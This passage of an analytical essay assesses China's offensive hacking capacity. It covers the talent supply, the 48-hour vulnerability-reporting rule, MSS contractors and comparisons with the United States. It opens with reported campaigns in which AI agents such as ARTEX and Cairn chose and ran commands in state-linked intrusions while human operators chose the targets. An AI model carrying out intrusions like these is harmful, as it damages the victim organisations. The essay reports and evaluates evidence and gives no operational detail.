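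In *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, Zorz (2026) explains that people still picked the campaign's targets and set its goals, while the models decided which commands to run. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. In one intrusion the operator also gave the agent material from earlier leaks.

Zorz describes a similar division of work in a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The security company Kaspersky found that the attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then waited two weeks. After they installed an AI agent, it took three to four days to gain control of the network's most powerful accounts. Kaspersky inferred from the language of the code comments and the attackers' working hours that the operator probably spoke Chinese, but could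 not link the campaign to a known group.

In November the security company Palo Alto Networks reported on another open-source framework, Cairn. A suspected China-linked group had used it with two Chinese models against at least 19 organisations and gained access or taken data at 10 of them, according to Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*. The company's research team, Unit 42, also investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI system found targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed results came from the hacker's manual work. Speaking Chinese is not evidence of working for the Chinese state, so this case and Kaspersky's may have nothing to do with the security services.

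The suspected breaches of US federal agencies may be the most important of these cases, but the public evidence about them is thin. On 4 December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that, according to US officials, hackers linked to China had most likely used ARTEX to break into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a system at the Agriculture Department, and an unclassified intelligence-analysis system used by the CIA and other agencies. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) reports that officials had become "more confident" about the link to China, but that it was unclear how serious the breaches were and none of the agencies had publicly named a culprit by that evening. China's embassy rejected the accusation as disinformation.

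The FBI's November alert on ARTEX did not connect the tool to the federal breaches or blame China for them, Pavithran notes in *US agency breaches raise alarm*. By early that month, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. According to IANS, Microsoft reported that the tool was used by both criminals and state groups, including Salt Typhoon. Because ARTEX has so many users, finding it on a network is, by itself, weak evidence of who put it there.

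### Replacing operators or multiplying them

Commenting on the federal breaches in *The New York Times*, Cary said that when a new tool offers a better way to hack, China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). This agrees with his 2021 prediction that they stood ready to adopt automated tools, but it does not show whether they will need fewer trained people once they have them.

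ARTEX typically tries known flaws that its targets have failed to patch, which is routine work that a state might otherwise give to large numbers of ordinary graduates. Meyers said that the attacks showed nothing new apart from their speed and scale. Hackers could also download ARTEX for free, so a country without China's schools and contests could use it too. According to Kapko, CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over.

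But replacing people makes most sense for an employer with a fixed amount of work. Cary told the *Times* that China's security services have "a long list of targets, including well-defended government agencies", according to IANS. If that list is longer than their staff can handle, they could keep everyone and attack more targets. CrowdStrike described ARTEX's effect on Vapor Panda as allowing "a small team to pursue a wider target set" than it could by hand, according to The Hacker News. In that case, automation would ease China's shortage of experienced hackers without making the existing ones redundant.

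Speed also has drawbacks. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said that users of ARTEX are "trading off on stealth" and on depth, Constantin reports. A service may accept that trade if it wants to read a foreign ministry's email for a week, but may still prefer a careful expert if it wants to stay hidden in a power network for years. Investigators are also more likely to notice fast, noisy campaigns, so the public cases may misrepresent how state hackers use AI overall.

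On the evidence so far, AI has mainly increased what operators can do. In the campaigns where the division of work is known, people chose the targets or stepped in at important moments. It is less clear how skilled those people had to be. CrowdStrike first identified Vapor Panda in 2021, so its operators probably had plenty of experience before they used ARTEX. Comparing experts and beginners using the same agents would be a much better test. If beginners did nearly as well, China's large numbers of graduates would be much less valuable to its security services than Cary assumes.

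The very best people could still become more valuable, because someone who finds a new flaw or builds a better tool can now pass the benefit to every operator who uses it. One engineer released ARTEX, and within months several hacking groups were using it against hundreds of organisations. Counts of graduates and contestants are a poor guide to such talent, because a country may need only a few of these people.

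## What the state gains, and what it means for competition with the United States

Cary's fourth premise is that Chinese law and a market of private hacking companies bring stolen data and the software flaws that researchers find to the state in ways that the United States does not match. There is much better evidence that reports of flaws reach the security services than that the services use those flaws in attacks.

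### The 48-hour rule

China's internet regulator, police ministry and industry ministry issued the rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They may not release code that shows how to exploit it.

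Cary had told Congress's commission that the rule applied to "any individual or company" doing business in China. *Sleight of hand* gives a narrower reading, in which independent researchers have no express duty to report to the ministry. But they may tell only the company that owns the product, and that company has to pass the report on. Cary and Del Rosso therefore call the result "near total collection". They trace the path of a reported flaw as follows:

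1. A researcher tells the manufacturer about a flaw, or the manufacturer finds it.
2. Within 48 hours, the manufacturer reports it to the industry ministry's database, which has separate branches for industrial equipment, vehicles, mobile apps and other products.
3. The ministry shares the report with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team.
4. The emergency team runs another database and distributes its data to partner organisations, which are meant to use it to protect their customers.
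5. These partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that works on "APT attack and defense", and Beijing TopSec, a military contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

The regulation, the emergency team's charter and its list of partners support each of these steps. Cary and Del Rosso did not trace an actual flaw from a company's report to its use in an attack. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can access the ministry's database, and the two researchers could not establish which users see which reports. They argue that organisations with hacking missions "would be negligent" if they ignored the data. It is reasonable to assume that an intelligence service would use it, but this is an inference from motive.

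Some evidence suggests that attackers use the reports. Microsoft found that Chinese groups used more previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect and called the rule a "likely" cause, though Microsoft had less than a year of data. China's public database of flaws in industrial equipment listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. One foreign manufacturer told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry, received no reports from others in return, and was hearing much less from researchers in China. The ministry may be holding back flaws that it could help manufacturers fix. Part of the decline could also be due to the ban on early publication and rivalry between agencies, which Cary and Del Rosso also describe.

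The MSS also has its own database, which is older than the rule. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the ministry delayed publishing severe flaws so that its hackers could use them first. The number of companies supplying this database grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the requirements for all 151 companies and estimated that the MSS receives at least 1,955 flaws a year from at least 1,190 researchers. The database does not show what each company actually delivered, and two companies could submit the same flaw.

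The best-documented case of an attack using a disclosed flaw comes from the Tianfu Cup, China's leading contest for hacking widely used products. Winnona DeSombre, a researcher who testified at the same 2022 hearing as Cary, says contestants' discoveries go to the government before the affected companies hear of them. Chinese spies used an Apple flaw shown at the 2018 contest for two months before anyone discovered and fixed it. In 2021 contestants demonstrated 30 new exploits against American products, 40 percent more than at Pwn2Own, the equivalent international contest. The Apple case shows how the state can use contests, but it happened three years before the 48-hour rule and so is weak evidence of the rule's effects.

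Other accounts often make firmer claims than this evidence supports. The World (2024) said the Atlantic Council report "makes clear" that state hackers receive and exploit the flaws. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, states as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* is more careful and concludes that the rules, contests and contractors "likely" sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws.

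In his testimony, Cary also overstated the rule's value, writing that it had "effectively bought at least $4m worth of research for free". He took the figure from Chinese researchers' earnings on one American platform in 2021, but the rule was in force for only the last four months of that year. The figure is better read as a rough guide to what a year of such research is worth.

Not everyone complies. In 2021 an engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used by millions of websites and applications, and reported it directly to the American organisation that maintains the software. DeSombre testified that the Chinese government suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. Cary thought other researchers might now hesitate to report flaws directly.

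A reserve of flaws also loses value quickly. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that companies took an average of nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. A service that wants to surprise a well-defended target therefore needs a steady supply of new flaws. The rule gives China's services flaws from private companies, in addition to those they find or buy themselves. American companies report flaws voluntarily, and the US government has no equivalent power to collect them.

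Even so, Cary and Del Rosso advised the United States against copying the rule. The American government does not defend private networks, so it could do little with the reports in the few days before a patch appeared. A central database would also attract foreign spies. They recommended that the roughly 300 organisations that verify and number flaws publish them faster, and that the American government study who in China is looking for flaws and in which products.

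### The contractors behind Hafnium

Hafnium is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers in early 2021. In July 2025 the US Justice Department released an indictment of two alleged members, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu. The department said they had worked for two Shanghai companies at the direction of the Shanghai State Security Bureau, a regional office of the MSS. Cary then searched the records of Zhang's company, Shanghai Firetech, as research for the SentinelLABS report *China's Covert Capabilities*.

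Cary found that companies named in the indictments had registered more than ten patents for intrusive data-collection tools. Firetech's patents covered software to recover files remotely from Apple computers and to collect evidence from routers. Later filings described tools for decrypting hard drives, controlling home networks and analysing smart appliances, which could help spies who target individuals. Nobody had publicly reported Hafnium using tools against Apple devices, but Firetech's chief executive had advertised a talk on getting past Apple's disk encryption in 2015, five years before the company sought its Apple patent.

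Firetech may also be larger than it looks. It paid insurance for only 32 full-time employees in Shanghai, but a subsidiary in Chongqing advertised for up to 25 interns in 2018 and is probably bigger than its parent.

Cary used these records to show what researchers miss when they track groups only by label. If Firetech sold its Apple software to another MSS office, researchers might see it in a different set of intrusions and track those under a different name. Anyone who judged Firetech by Hafnium's known activity would then underestimate the company. Cary thinks campaigns now tracked under other names very likely belong to Firetech.

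The patents are weaker evidence than the indictment. A filing does not show that a tool worked or that anyone used it, and SentinelLABS acknowledges that the tools may never have been used in an attack. Cary suspects an offensive purpose partly because he found no advertisements for the tools, but a company that sells forensic software to the police might not advertise either. He also told The Record that agencies such as the CIA use similar tools, so owning them would not by itself put China ahead.

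The contractor market is uneven. Cary puts i-SOON near the bottom, with low-paid contracts and poor morale. Its competitor Chengdu 404 had steadier business, and the MSS worked more closely with Firetech and Xu's company, giving them specific tasks. Some ministry offices have also set up their own front companies. The state has many suppliers, but it gets less good work from them than one would expect from their number.

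The state may also pass flaws to its contractors. On 5 January 2021 a Taiwanese researcher known as Orange Tsai announced that he had found a very powerful flaw, and Hafnium began exploiting the same Exchange flaws that month. Cary suggests that the Shanghai bureau may have stolen the research and passed it to Xu and Zhang. He has no direct evidence, though another indictment describes the ministry's Guangdong office giving malware to its hired hackers. If he is right, one of China's most damaging campaigns began with espionage, months before the 48-hour rule existed.

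### The Five-Year Plan forecast

Contractors also steal technology to sell. Late in 2025, Cary predicted that they would read detailed versions of the 15th Five-Year Plan to learn what Chinese customers would buy. China's 2015 industrial strategy, Made in China 2025, had named the technologies the country wanted. Cary explains that this also showed the FBI what to protect, and Beijing became more secretive about its goals. He expected some of those goals to become public again when ministries published their versions of the new plan by early 2026.

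The targets of one later campaign fit the forecast but are only weak evidence for it. Jones reported in November 2026 that the suspected China-linked group that used the AI tool Cairn had targeted American defence and semiconductor companies. Chinese hackers were stealing from such companies long before the new plan, and Hafnium itself had long attacked defence contractors. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) also lists civil society groups among the targets, which have little technology to steal. A better test would be whether thefts shifted towards technologies that the ministries had newly listed, ideally with evidence that a contractor sold what it stole to a Chinese company.

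### Cary's comparison with the United States

Cary's best-known judgement of how China compares with the United States is in *Downrange*, where he calls the spread of cyber ranges further evidence that China has reached "near-peer status". He does not define the term, and a count of training facilities cannot show how close the two countries' capabilities are.

In his testimony, Cary said that Chinese universities probably lead American ones in developing offensive techniques, because the US government does not work with universities on such research. It certifies some as centres of excellence in cyber research, but he saw "by no means a pipeline" of offensive work from them to the government. His comparison covers only universities, and American agencies can also do the research themselves or buy it from companies. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*,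 says that *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a 2025 Atlantic Council report on how the two countries obtain exploits, drew on interviews with leaders of such companies.

Cary doubted that sanctions on Chinese universities would slow the country's hacking. Hackers mostly need a computer, an internet connection and training, none of which export controls can easily withhold. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing transcript, he added that China could rehire the same people at another institution and reopen the same laboratory under a new name. He still thought universities with an operational role belonged near the top of a sanctions list, and suggested restricting Shanghai Jiao Tong and Southeast universities. He wanted to keep American technology and expertise from their other departments, where research often depends on advanced equipment.

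Cary favoured cooperation on defensive research. When someone finds a flaw in a product and the manufacturer fixes it, every user is safer, and Cary thought the United States might gain more from this than China does. Researchers outside the United States earned 85 percent of the payments on the platform he studied. Sanctions can interrupt this help. Cary and Del Rosso cite an earlier Atlantic Council study which found that certain foreign companies reported far fewer flaws after the United States restricted trade with them. However, the 48-hour rule makes cooperation riskier because the Chinese state may learn of a flaw before the manufacturer has patched it.

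Cary wanted more Americans to study computer science. He noted that only about 1 percent of US high school students were taking the advanced computer science course, although the share of schools teaching computer science had risen from 35 percent in 2018 to over 50 percent in 2021. He also recommended the cautious step of following 13 National Science Foundation grants meant to add AI to university cybersecurity courses. The results could inform what the government requires of the programmes it certifies.

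He also urged policymakers to hold public contests, and pointed out that the United States had run no successor to its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge while China had held more than a dozen rounds of its own version. DARPA announced a successor in 2023, though there is no sign that his advice prompted it. The AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build AI systems that could find and patch flaws in open-source software, and Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize in August 2025. DARPA had the finalists release their systems publicly, which fits Cary's view that defensive research is worth sharing but also means that Chinese researchers can use the systems.

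### From supply to advantage

Other assessments of the balance vary widely. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, put the United States alone in its top tier and China in the second (Beecroft, 2021, *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*). The next year DeSombre rejected "near-peer" as too weak and told the commission that China's offensive capabilities matched or exceeded America's. Rob Joyce, a former senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), later said that China was approaching "peer status", according to MeriTalk. In *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a 2026 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Nikita Shah puts China ahead in some offensive areas and cites Dutch military intelligence, which considers the two countries "on an even footing".

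They disagree partly because they measure different things. The institute's ranking covered every aspect of cyber power. DeSombre objected that it used semiconductor sales to measure dependence, when manufacturing matters more to the security of supply. She also thought analysts gave too much credit to sophisticated attacks such as Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. In her view, analysts should judge an attack by whether it achieves its goal, and China often succeeds with simple methods. That is a good standard for a single operation, but China's successes against American networks also reflect how poorly those networks are defended, and they don't show how well American hackers do in China.

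If China is gaining an advantage, it should have more of whatever is scarce, most obviously people. U.S. Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, says that China has the world's largest cyber workforce, but that the United States and its allies together can exceed it in quality. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen (formerly DeSombre), who wrote the 2025 Atlantic Council report, told Lawfare that numbers matter because finding flaws is "highly manual" work. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* argues instead that China relies on a small pool of elite civilian hackers to find critical weaknesses. Both could be right, since a country that trains more people has a better chance of finding exceptional ones.

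New flaws are scarce too, but many operations do not need them. ARTEX mostly tries known flaws, and DeSombre described Chinese hackers succeeding with flaws for which fixes had been available for years. In SentinelOne's forecasts, Cary's colleague Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade writes that many vulnerable organisations escape only because no attacker has got round to them yet. Attackers are limited here by time, and AI agents can help them reach more of these organisations in the time they have. The 48-hour rule is likely to matter most for attacks on the smaller number of networks that keep their software up to date.

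Some American experts think their country's main weakness is organisation. At a House hearing in January 2026, Frank Cilluffo of Auburn University said the United States would be "hamstrung" until it fully integrated cyber operations into military doctrine, according to Nextgov's *Experts press for large‑scale US offensive cyber operations at House hearing* (2026). CSIS contrasts America's rigid way of buying offensive tools with China's "thriving—if chaotic" private suppliers, and says cuts since 2025 have crippled the main US cyber agencies. If they are right, the remedies Cary emphasised, such as better high school teaching, would take years to help and would not address the immediate problem.

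China's hackers do not yet seem to lack the AI models they need for routine work. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda used DeepSeek and another commercial model. Finding new flaws in well-tested software may require stronger models, which could give the United States an advantage that Cary's early reports did not anticipate. CSIS mentions suggestions, without offering evidence, that China built an equivalent of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, years before the American one. Vapor Panda's use of commercial models doesn't support the idea, although a government might well reserve a secret system for harder targets.

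All these comparisons depend on a public record that covers China far better than the United States. American security companies and prosecutors regularly publish details of Chinese intrusions. The Chinese companies Antiy and Qihoo 360 have published analyses of NSA and CIA operations, but DeSombre notes that these analyses relied heavily on leaked American files and gave outsiders too little information to check their claims. SentinelLABS adds that since 2021 China has coordinated such reports with state propaganda.

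Public evidence cannot establish whether China or the United States is ahead in hacking, or whether the gap is closing, because both countries keep much of their capability secret. DeSombre warned that China's real capabilities probably exceed what researchers can document, and the same is true of the United States. In one known case, a contractor for the MSS was using NSA hacking tools a year before they leaked to the public, probably after seeing them used against Chinese targets and copying them. American hackers had evidently been active in China, and the Chinese had caught at least some of them. When General Paul Nakasone led Cyber Command, he told lawmakers that China was a "near-peer adversary" and that America's own offensive capability was "the best", according to the 315th Airlift Wing. He was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to say so, because he saw publicising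 that capability as a deterrent.
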